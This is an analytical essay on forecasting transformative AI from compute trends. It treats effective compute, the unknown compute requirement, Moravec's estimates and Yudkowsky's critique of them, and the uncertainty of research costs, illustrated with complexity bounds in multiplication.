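# Forecasting Transformative AI from Compute Trends When the Required Compute Is Unknown

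## The parts of a forecast made from a compute trend

Compute-based forecasting uses the growth of computing power to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually human level. The forecaster estimates how much computation such a system would need, extrapolates how much AI developers can use, and finds the year when the available computation reaches the required amount. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg pioneered the method, and all three based their estimate of the required computation on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. Moravec published his first forecast in 1988. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in her 2020 biological anchors report, estimated the required computation in other ways but kept the rest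 of the method.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the central estimates of compute-based models fall in the 2030s, whereas forecasts from five years earlier had pointed to mid-century. These models use years of data to project how much compute will be available, but they rely on argument to estimate how much transformative AI will need, because nobody has built it yet.

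### Training compute, algorithms and effective compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds data through the formula and adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. The total for a model is its training compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) compares this total to a distance, since the time a journey takes depends on the vehicle. The total normally covers only the final training run. It excludes developers' earlier trial runs and inference, the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

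As a rule of thumb, the compute used to train a standard language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. John Crox, in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), uses this rule to get about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Forecasters count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

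Developers also learn to do more with each FLOP. The usual way to put a number on this appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Draw a graph with training compute along the bottom, in factors of ten, and ability up the side. With a fixed set of methods, ability climbs along a line as compute grows. A better method moves the whole line to the left, so that the same ability now costs, say, a third of the compute. Algorithmic progress is this fall in cost over time. (Ho prefers "software progress", since better training data probably accounts for much of it.)

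Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The reference year matters when comparing figures. Crox uses FLOP at 2022 methods, which converts Llama 3.1's 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP to roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

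The single multiplier is convenient but may be a poor approximation. It assumes that a new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, though that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If gains do grow with scale like this, some of what looks like steady invention comes from larger training runs and would fade if the runs stopped growing. The two factors in effective compute would then not be independent, and a forecaster who assumes slower growth in one should assume slower growth in the other.

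### What the dates are dates of

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, though definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In the survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. A compute requirement therefore makes sense only if the milestone is stated.

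Some recent forecasts replace compute with a direct measure of ability, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a human expert takes. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.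 METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, version of 5 November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their day, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and about 10,000-fold over the whole period. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Together, these two rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the 5-fold estimate.

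The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in frontier training. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold (0.40 orders of magnitude) a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. Training compute has grown faster than chip supply partly because leading developers have taken a growing share of the chips and trained for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

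The dashboard has no figure for algorithmic efficiency. Ho's best guess is that it improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, but he says this guess could easily change. Published central estimates run from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. With margins of error included, the estimates Ho compares range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

Outsiders have to estimate all of these rates, but some require much more guesswork than others. A developer can count the FLOP in its own training run, while everyone else has to estimate the number from the model's parameters and data if the developer has published them, or from weaker evidence if it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists a "low-precision" estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, imputed from the model's scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. Such an estimate may be good enough for a growth trend, but it can't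 be used as evidence of how ability depends on compute, because it already assumes a relationship between the two.

Figures for chip sales come mainly from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that "All of our figures are estimates". These estimates can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The differences are about 15% or less, which is very small for a forecast measured in orders of magnitude.

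Algorithmic efficiency has no such check. To estimate it, a researcher needs the compute, ability and release date of many models, and the first two are often estimates themselves. One approach picks a level of ability and tracks how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies progress of 5¹²-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold. The other approach fits a statistical model to all the data together, but the result then depends heavily on the assumptions. One of Ho's own papers assumed that software quality was equal across developers at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Almost all the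 estimates also miss much of the gain from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, because few companies publish how much compute it takes.

Estimates agree more than this suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and an academic group, in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, roughly a 3- to 4-fold gain each year. A rate of "several times a year" looks well supported, but choosing a more exact figure is a matter of judgement, and the forecast date depends on that choice.

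### From a growth rate to a date

Every forecast of this kind has three parts. The first is an input trend, such as the growth of effective compute. The second is a relation between input and ability, which in the simplest forecasts is just the claim that a system with enough effective compute will have the ability in question. The third is a threshold, the value on the trend's scale at which the forecaster says the technology will arrive. The forecaster uses the threshold in place of the requirement, which is the amount that will actually be needed.

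Even with a good trend, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of the threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. This is a regular trend in ability itself, so forecasters don't need to convert from compute, but they still don't know how many more points AGI would take.

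Let C be the effective compute of today's largest training runs, R the requirement in the same units, and g the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year. After t years the available amount is C × 10^(gt). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives

t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

The top line is the distance still to cover, in factors of ten, and g is the speed.

For a worked example, take the growth rates that Scott Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's report from 2026. Drawing on Crox's comparison, Alexander has physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and its efficiency 3.0-fold, for a total of 10.7-fold after rounding, or g ≈ 1.03. Cotra and Davidson, by his account, had expected a total of only 3.6-fold, or g ≈ 0.56. (Crox's own text has about 12-fold against about 2.5-fold, so even the record of what happened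 and what forecasters expected is a little blurred.)

If the forecaster's R is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the date moves by 3 / g years whatever the values of R and C, because R enters the formula only through its logarithm. That is about 2.9 years at 10.7-fold growth and about 5.4 years at 3.6-fold growth. The table adds a slower and a faster case.

| Growth of effective compute a year | Origin of the rate | g | Shift in date if R is wrong by a factor of 10 | Shift if R is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
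|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's expectation, according to Astral Codex Ten | 0.56 | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | Recent growth, according to Astral Codex Ten | 1.03 | 1.0 year | 2.9 years |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's 5-fold for compute times Ho's 10-fold for software | 1.70 | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |

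So not knowing R makes the forecast date more uncertain when the trend is slower. As long as effective compute grows tenfold a year, a forecaster can be wrong about R by a factor of a thousand and still name a date within about three years of the right one.

An estimate of the required compute could plausibly be wrong by three orders of magnitude. Davidson's model originally put the requirement for automating the whole economy at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods. Crox lowered it to 2 × 10³², mainly by judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure that Crox calls hard to ground empirically. With C at about 10²⁷ FLOP, Crox's rough estimate for those systems, and growth of 10.7-fold a year, the formula gives 5.1 years for the lower requirement and 8.7 for the higher. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, it gives 9.5 and 16.2. The lower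 requirement, which rests mainly on one contestable judgement about present-day automation, therefore shortens the forecast by 3.6 years at the faster rate and nearly 7 at the slower.

An error in C shifts the forecast as much as a proportionally equal error in R, because only the ratio of the two matters. An error in g scales the whole wait, so it matters most when the requirement is far away. The formula also holds g constant, which serious models do not. Davidson's model lets AI speed up its own development, and Crox has compute growth tapering off as training runs become too expensive. Either change affects when compute reaches R but doesn't help estimate R.

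Forecasters can correct their estimates of C as new disclosures appear, and they can estimate g from a record that grows longer every year. They will have no disclosures or record to check R against until someone builds the technology. What can a forecaster say about the date without assuming a value for R?

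## The step from a rising trend to a date

In its simplest form, a forecast made from a compute trend is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The computing power available to AI developers will keep rising at a known rate.
2. Human-level AI needs a certain amount of computing power, R, and that amount is enough.
3. At the known rate, developers will have R in year Y.
4. So human-level AI will arrive in about year Y.

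Records of computer speeds and prices support only the first premise, because they show how much computing power people could buy each year, not how much a human-level system needs. The third premise is calculated from the other two, so it is no more reliable than the weaker of them.

The second premise also contains two claims, that R is sufficient for human-level AI and that R is necessary for it. If R is sufficient, human-level AI should arrive by year Y, as long as somebody uses the computing power to build it straight away. If R is necessary, human-level AI can't arrive before year Y. A forecaster who predicts "about year Y" has to defend both claims.

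### Moravec's estimate

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec based his compute requirement on the human retina, nerve tissue that researchers understand fairly well. By his count, the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion (10⁹), instructions a second.

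In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. By 1998 he had switched to scaling by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that tissue as specialised as the retina could represent the rest of the brain. His own rough count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex came to 10¹⁶.

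Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second when playing chess, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction. A tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check could hardly have failed.

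The figure is the rate at which a machine must compute to run a humanlike mind, whereas most later forecasts estimate the total computation needed to train one. Moravec did expect training to be more demanding than running the mind. He imagined factories doing the learning on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copying the results into every robot.

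His dates changed more than his requirement did. The table follows his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Time of forecast | Operations a second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked processors, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
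| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between Moravec's first forecast and his last, the requirement rose a hundredfold, while the price of the machine fell more than a millionfold. He had stopped expecting anyone to pay for an AI supercomputer. In 1998 he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when there were millions of real ones. Most of the delay in his dates therefore came from his changed view of budgets, which belongs to the first premise. Even that premise requires the forecaster to guess what developers will spend, as well as to project computer prices. Developers have since paid for AI supercomputers, contrary to Moravec's expectation, and rising budgets now account for most of the growth in training compute.

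### What Moravec predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, criticized this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of mostly invented conversations. In the first, a fictional Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive around 2010.

Several readers objected that the real Moravec had made no such prediction. The prediction seems to come from a sentence about hardware in *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The book gives later dates for AI itself. It describes a robot that will work alongside people in half a century, or around 2038, reasoning far better than a human and perceiving and moving about as well. It also puts human equivalence 40 years away,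 in 2028, although readers disagree about whether Moravec meant intelligent machines or only cheap hardware.

The hardware forecast was good. Yudkowsky credits Moravec with it and dates the first supercomputer with 10¹³ operations a second to 2008. But by Moravec's own account, several machines had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

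So 2010 is a poor reading of the book. Moravec did, however, use his hardware dates to guide his AI dates. In the 1998 commentary he said he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and he called computer power the "pacing factor" for the field. In the paper he expected machines to overtake people in every skill within another half century. He thus gave dates almost thirty years apart while using the same trend and the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

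### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's objection applies whichever date Moravec had in mind. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but Yudkowsky thinks that knowledge is much harder to measure and that almost nothing is known about how the compute requirement depends on it.

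In symbols, let C(t) be the compute available at time t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the compute that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Since people rarely forget how to build things, K rises and R falls. Available compute rises at the same time, so it should eventually reach R. Yudkowsky accepts this and is confident that AGI will come at some point. But a forecaster who knows only the trend in available compute can't work out when it will reach R.

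He illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true, people would know how fast the danger was growing, but they couldn't date the disaster without knowing today's minimum. If the cleverest person who wanted to destroy the Earth had an IQ of 150, a current minimum of 160 would put the disaster 15 years away, and a minimum of 200 would put it 75 years away.

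The fictional Moravec replies that his estimate of the brain's computing power may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that this is only ten years of progress in computing, so AI should still come between 2000 and 2020. (Ten years assumes that computing power doubles every year. At the 18-month doubling that Moravec reported for the 1980s, it would be fifteen.) The arithmetic is sound, because the date depends on the logarithm of R, but the argument requires some limit on how wrong R can be. Yudkowsky denies that the brain provides one. A brain shows how much computation evolution used, with methods very unlike an engineer's. He sees no reason to think that engineers are equally likely to need more or less than that, so he sees no reason to centre a forecast on it.

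Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the number to help, and he thinks the same is true of computation. The comparison is a fair warning against matching quantities across very different machines, but it goes too far. More watts improve a computer's abilities only if they are used to do more computing, whereas more computing had visibly improved robots. According to Moravec, programs could track a white line at a million instructions per second and follow a road at a hundred million.

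Moravec recognised that the computing power required depends on what researchers know. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he explains that his figure for the brain assumes programs that copy the function of a few hundred neurons at a time. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power, perhaps much more, but less invention, because researchers could copy the brain's wiring. A more abstract design would take less computing power but far more ingenuity. He wrote that we don't know whether such a program could run on the computers of the time or whether even the most efficient possible program would need far more powerful ones.

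If the requirement falls at a steady rate of a orders of magnitude a year while physical compute grows at c, the two lines cross after

t = (log₁₀ R₀ − log₁₀ C₀) / (c + a)

where R₀ and C₀ are today's values. This is the earlier formula for effective compute, in which a falling requirement in physical FLOP becomes a fixed one. R₀ is still in it and still unknown. The formula also assumes that today's methods would produce AGI if someone ran them with enough compute. If they wouldn't at any affordable scale, R₀ is astronomically large or has no value at all, and the date depends on when somebody finds a better method.

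Forecasters now know more about how fast methods improve than Moravec could in 1988, though estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. These estimates describe how quickly the compute needed for abilities that models already have is falling. Nobody has observed such a fall in the compute needed for human-level AI, which could fall at a different rate.

Yudkowsky concludes that ignorance of any one of the three factors is enough to invalidate the prediction. That is right for a prediction of a particular year, but the trend can still be useful for predicting a range of years. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a forecaster who could confine R to six orders of magnitude could confine the date to about six years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can confine R that well. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, thought that biological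 anchors could at least suggest soft bounds, while Yudkowsky thought they told forecasters nothing useful about R.

### Necessary and sufficient amounts

Long before Yudkowsky's essay, researchers who accepted Moravec's trend disagreed about R. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough. He joked that the field still lacked the theoretical work of two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy recommended *Mind Children* when Moravec's publisher asked for his opinion, and in his notes for the *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He could accept the whole trend without deriving a date from it, because he thought computers had already reached R.

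The 1998 commentators made the point more generally. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks, called speed "just one necessary condition" and said the machine also needed the proper structure. He pointed to Japan's fifth-generation project, which had promised very fast logical inference and achieved little. Robin Hanson, an economist, questioned Moravec's evidence that AI improves at the pace of hardware, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they seemed limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much knowledge a program had, where there was no particular reason for progress to follow hardware.

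Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that performs 100 million instructions a second, a requirement of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for AI, and computing power that doubles every year at a given price. The researchers' machines reach the requirement in year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the savings on computers for the rest, AI could come in year 19. With ten researchers and ten supercomputers, it could come in year 14. But these earlier dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error.

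Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it lacked the number of trials that AI would take, the cost of each, and a "production function" for how fast researchers with given computers could carry them out. Without these, the model gives the year when the hardware is ready but leaves open whether anyone will know how to use it. Yudkowsky asked for something similar 23 years later. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom considered separately how long hardware would take to match the brain and how people might create the software, though he still expected superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

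The 2019 forum post *On AI and Compute* shows why the date of a hardware milestone is not enough to forecast when AGI will arrive. OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. The post assumed that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and multiplied this by 18 years, the time a person takes to grow up, to get about 10²⁵ operations. If the trend continued, developers would reach this total within a year, and the equivalent of 300 years a little over a year later. A person would need roughly 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played in training. The post predicted that developers would pass both milestones and then wait an unknown time for better algorithms, so it did not forecast AGI for those dates. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well beyond both milestones, and did not produce AGI.

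The same post describes two opposite reactions to OpenAI's trend. Its author at first took the rapid growth in compute as a sign that powerful AI was closer than it had seemed. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more pessimistic. Observers already knew roughly how much AI had improved. If that improvement had taken tens of thousands of times more compute, then each increase in compute had improved AI less than they thought, and the growth in compute could not last. The two disagreed about how AI's abilities depend on compute, which the graph they were both using doesn't show.

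### A threshold or a slope

So far, we have assumed that human-level AI arrives at a single value of R. Moravec often described it differently. His 1998 paper compares human skills to a landscape and computing power to water that slowly floods it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers match humans at a skill when the water reaches its height.

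On this picture, each task has its own compute requirement, so a date for "AI" depends on which tasks the forecaster counts. A forecaster who wants machines that do every job as well as a person has to wait until the highest requirement is met, but large economic effects may come well before then. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that useful robots "don't need full human-scale brainpower". He expected a succession of products with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse-like mammal, a primate and finally a human, each paying for the development of the next.

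When capabilities arrive gradually, forecasters can learn something about R from the tasks that machines have already mastered, but not how much compute the remaining tasks require. Moravec estimated those requirements from animal brains, so his estimates depend on the same extrapolation as his figure for humans.

### Compute as the fastest-changing input

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had long worked on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on compute in the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that a forecaster should ideally model compute, human labour and time together, but that compute deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while research labour has grown by only a few. He also thought that plausible ways of dividing the credit for past progress give hardware the larger share,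 especially since many software ideas became useful, or even testable, only when computers were fast enough.

Shulman used this to decide how to spread probability over time rather than to name a year. If nobody knows which order of magnitude of compute is needed, a period in which compute grows through several orders of magnitude should get more of the probability than one in which it grows through few. AGI is then more likely during a rapid build-up of compute, and less likely in any given year after the build-up ends. This method doesn't require a point estimate of R, but it does require a range for R, and the build-up has to cover a good part of that range.

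One objection was that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, since even a constant number of people will add good ideas every year. A comparison of chess programs by the AI researcher Paul Christiano also showed that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on how one measures it. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute, so hardware looks more important by that measure. But if the target is the level of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs could not practically reach that level on faster machines.

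A forecaster can't assume that today's methods will reach AGI with more compute, just as someone in 1995 couldn't assume that the methods of that time would reach the 2015 level of play with more compute. Shulman's argument is still good advice about what to model, because compute is the input with the best data and the past few years of AI progress have depended on enormous increases in it. Yudkowsky objects to inferring a date from the growth of compute, which Shulman didn't do.

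Karnofsky defended Moravec's record as well as his method. He argued that the forecast should be compared with other views from the time, and that most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Karnofsky himself expected transformative AI around 2060, but even if Moravec's forecast was 2010 to 2020, he found it impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build. The dates in *Mind Children* itself, 2028 to 2038, look even better now that the central estimates of compute-based models fall in the 2030s.

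If AGI arrives in the 2030s, Moravec's forecast will have been close partly because two of his errors offset each other, so its accuracy would be weaker evidence for his method. Training has taken far more computation than he allowed for. Grok 4's training run would take about 160 years at 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is a thousand times his 1998 figure for the brain. Developers have also spent far more than he expected.

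### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, which he attributes to the writer Charles Platt and which holds that people who forecast strong AI always put it thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fit this pattern, with a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suggested, partly in jest, that the report's adjustable assumptions had helped produce a thirty-year forecast, which sounds reasonable in any decade.

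Platt's own remark seems to have been slightly different, with thirty years being how long people had already been making such claims. The source is a 1993 talk by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, excerpted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the trend in hardware, and noted Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To keep his forecast from depending on when it was read, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

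In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions and found some evidence for the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years in the future, but none for the saying that forecasters expect it just before their own deaths. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

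Readers of Yudkowsky's essay plotted a similar collection of forecasts against Platt's thirty-year line. Matthew Barnett thought the fit was good enough for a half-joking law, and another reader estimated that forecasts since 1994 had typically put AI about 35 years away. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought a line fitted to the points would lie some way from Platt's and would have suggested a later date than Cotra's. He added that if AI does arrive around the middle of the century, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for the past few decades.

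The pattern is a reason to check whether a forecaster chose values for uncertain inputs to reach a comfortable date. It can't show that a particular forecast is wrong, since any technology that arrives was once thirty years away. The compute-based forecasts of 2026 also don't fit the pattern, because their central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s, roughly four to thirteen years away.

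## Why the cost of solving a hard problem is uncertain beforehand

Giving every child a laptop would be an enormous job, but we can estimate its cost by multiplying the price of one laptop by the number of children. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasted jobs like this with building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers, and creating a machine superintelligence. He thought nobody had a good idea of what these would cost, even to an order of magnitude.

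He also suggested a rough test for this degree of ignorance. Let D be the amount of resources at which somebody solves the problem. A person doesn't know the order of magnitude of D if they would give no range from X to 10X more than a 30% chance of containing it. The compute requirement R for human-level AI is a special case of D, with compute as the resource.

Repetition makes the laptops predictable. An editor can estimate moderately well how long one page will take to proofread, and can estimate better for a long book because the errors in the single-page estimates average out. But people solve a research problem only once, and they often have no similar problems to compare it with.

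### Upper and lower bounds

Any working method gives an upper bound on D. If a slow, repetitive method takes 100,000 hours, D is at most 100,000 hours, though a cleverer method might take 100. Lower bounds are much harder to get because they require an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Failing to find a faster method isn't enough, since someone may find one later. Some lower bounds are easy (a project with a routine part that takes 1,000 hours must take at least 1,000 hours), but these tend to be far below the time the best known method takes.

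In computer science, upper and lower bounds on the cost of a problem are both theorems, so the gap between them is known. One example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method needs n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating his method on larger blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81. Others lowered the exponent to about 2.37 over the following decades, and in October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25. Throughout this time the best lower bound on the exponent was 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down.

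In November 2026 OpenAI proved that 2.25 is also the lower bound. Markus Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI checked the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. He adds that the number surprised the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson less than the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

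The same paper contained another lower bound, which OpenAI hadn't announced. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly every yes-or-no question about n bits needs a number of logic gates that grows exponentially with n. Yet for half a century nobody could prove that an ordinary problem needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers noticed that OpenAI's proof does this for checking a list for duplicates, which needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive a. This is barely more than n. Ryan Williams of MIT, one of the two researchers, said the question had been almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

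Without proofs, researchers relied on beliefs that were wrong in both directions. Many had hoped that the exponent for matrix multiplication would be 2, which was too optimistic. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size, was too pessimistic. Hundreds of papers had built on it by the time OpenAI published a disproof in October 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

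### Multiplying large numbers

The school method for multiplying whole numbers multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n² steps. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

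The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, split each number into two halves. If the halves are a and b for one number and c and d for the other, the product depends on ac, bd and the sum ad + bc. Computing these directly takes four smaller multiplications, but ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three are enough. Repeating the split down to single digits brings the total for two n-digit numbers to about n^1.585 multiplications.

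In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the Fourier transform, explained below, to reduce the number of steps much further. They also conjectured that the best possible method would take n log n steps. According to Communications of the ACM, nobody found anything significantly faster than their method for more than three decades. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached the conjectured figure in 2019 with the method in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. The table gives each formula's value for numbers of a billion digits, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

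| Method | Steps for n digits | Steps for a billion digits |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n² | 10¹⁸ |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | n^1.585 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | n log n log log n | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | n log n | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Most computer scientists believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers could not take fewer than n log n steps, although CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out in its account of the 2019 method that this had not been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm that takes very slightly fewer. A summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) called this probably the most shocking of the several hundred results released that day, because few people had expected anyone to get below n log n.

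The Fourier transform takes a list of N samples, such as points in a sound recording, and works out how strong each frequency is. The standard fast method takes about N log N operations, and most experts thought no method could do better. In November OpenAI proved that the transform needs at least a constant times N√(log N) operations. It also gave a method that takes about N times a power of log N, where the power can be as close to one-half as desired. OpenAI checked both bounds in Lean. The uncertainty is now almost gone, though it is still open whether a method can reach N√(log N) up to a constant factor.

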